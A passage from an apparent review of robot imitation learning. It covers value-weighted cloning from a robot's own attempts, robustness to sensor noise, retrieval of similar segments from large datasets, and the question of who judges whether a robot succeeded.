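In *Value from Observations*, Bloesch, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2025) also let a robot learn from its own attempts, but they do not sort the attempts or use the expert's actions. Their simplest method again gives expert steps a reward of 1 and all others 0. It learns a value for each state, which reflects how much of the future is likely to look like the expert data. It then clones the robot's own actions, giving more weight to those that lead to higher-value states.

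All the experiments were in simulation. The researchers built datasets of graded quality by training cloned policies on one to 1,000 demonstrations and recording 1,000 episodes from each policy. These datasets are closer to what a learning robot would collect than the usual mixture of perfect and random runs. On the walking and running robots, SMODICE and DILO rarely improved on the policy that had produced the data, while the new methods often did. On the usual mixture, SMODICE and DILO did better than the new methods, which did worse than plain cloning. Good scores on the standard benchmark are therefore a poor guide to how well a method will learn from a robot's own half-successful attempts.

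With human demonstrations of three manipulation tasks, the simplest method improved performance on most of the datasets, but the results were less conclusive. Bloesch and colleagues point out that a policy may become more like the expert but still fail, leaving the success rate unchanged.

They then ran the full cycle for 20 rounds, with each new policy collecting 1,000 episodes for the next. The method improved steadily on most of the walking and running robots and on two of the three manipulation tasks. At a minute per attempt, a real arm would need two weeks of continuous operation to do the same. Gao and colleagues add that people often have to supervise real attempts and reset the scene, and that a failure can leave the robot unable to continue.

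Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, test whether extra data help when conditions change after training. They also use only simulated robots. They train a policy by discriminator-weighted cloning on expert and mixed-quality data, then add random noise to the robot's sensor readings. Averaged over the four standard robots, their method and plain cloning of the expert data both scored 97 without noise. At the highest noise level, their method scored 50 and plain cloning scored 6.

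The variety of the extra data mattered more than its quality. With only the best of it, the score at the highest noise level was 8. Adding mediocre data and recordings from a policy in training raised the score to 38, and then adding random behaviour raised it to 50. Each step also added more data, so variety may not explain the whole gain, but the result fits ILID's success with random recordings.

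Yoon and Seo's learner can also keep learning while it runs. If it stays in unfamiliar states for 20 steps, it updates its discriminator and clones its own recent actions, weighted by how expert-like they seem. This improved performance in the noisy simulations. It would be risky on a real robot, because the learner relies on its own estimates of what looks expert in the situations where it has the least evidence.

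### Retrieving useful segments

Robotics groups have spent thousands of hours building large shared datasets, but *What Matters in Learning from Large-Scale Datasets for Robot Manipulation* notes that there is still no systematic understanding of what they should contain. A retrieval method uses the demonstration as a search query to find the most similar segments in such a dataset. It then trains only on those segments and the demonstration, instead of weighting every step in the dataset. In effect, retrieved segments get a weight of 1 and the rest of the dataset gets 0.

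In *HAND Me the Data* (2025), the query can be the path of a person's hand. The method first filters the archive by what the scene looks like, then compares movements using dynamic time warping, which lines up two paths even if one is slower. For example, a hand that passes through positions 0, 1 and 2 perfectly matches a robot that passes through 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2. The method can also match part of a longer recording, so a pull at the microwave door could come from a recording that mostly shows something else.

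An earlier method, STRAP, compares only images. It can confuse a pull with a push, since both show a hand at a handle. Movement alone isn't enough either, because opening a microwave and opening a cupboard may follow the same path. *HAND Me the Data* reports that its method retrieved more segments showing the demonstrated task than STRAP did, and that the visual filter increased the number of relevant segments by 30%.

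Later work includes *ReGIL* (2026), which uses retrieval to guide learning from just one demonstration, and *Data Retrieval with Importance Weights for Few-Shot Imitation Learning* (2025), which brings importance weights back into the selection. Counting relevant segments, as *HAND Me the Data* does, is a useful way to check whether the system found the right examples before training a policy. But a retrieved segment can show the right task done in the wrong way, such as pulling hard where the demonstrator pulled gently.

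### Who decides whether the robot succeeded

In all the robot trials above, the experimenter defined success. This is reasonable when the experimenter also set the task. Sagheb and Losey's students knew they were supposed to hit a puck, so a robot that hits it has recovered at least that part of what they intended. But the number of hits doesn't show whether a student was aiming for a corner or trying to keep the puck slow.

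For everyday tasks, the result can depend on the choice of criterion. Gao and colleagues give the example of a cup-washing robot that may make all the right movements and still leave the cup dirty, so somebody has to check for cleanliness separately.

Demonstrators could judge for themselves whether a robot succeeded, but Mandlekar and colleagues, Sagheb and Losey, and Huang and colleagues all report task performance rather than demonstrators' opinions. A direct test would be to train a policy with each method on each demonstrator's recordings alone, show that person the resulting robots without naming the methods, and ask which one did what they had meant. This test would not have worked with the air hockey study's pooled policies, because each learned from a mixture of 20 people's play.
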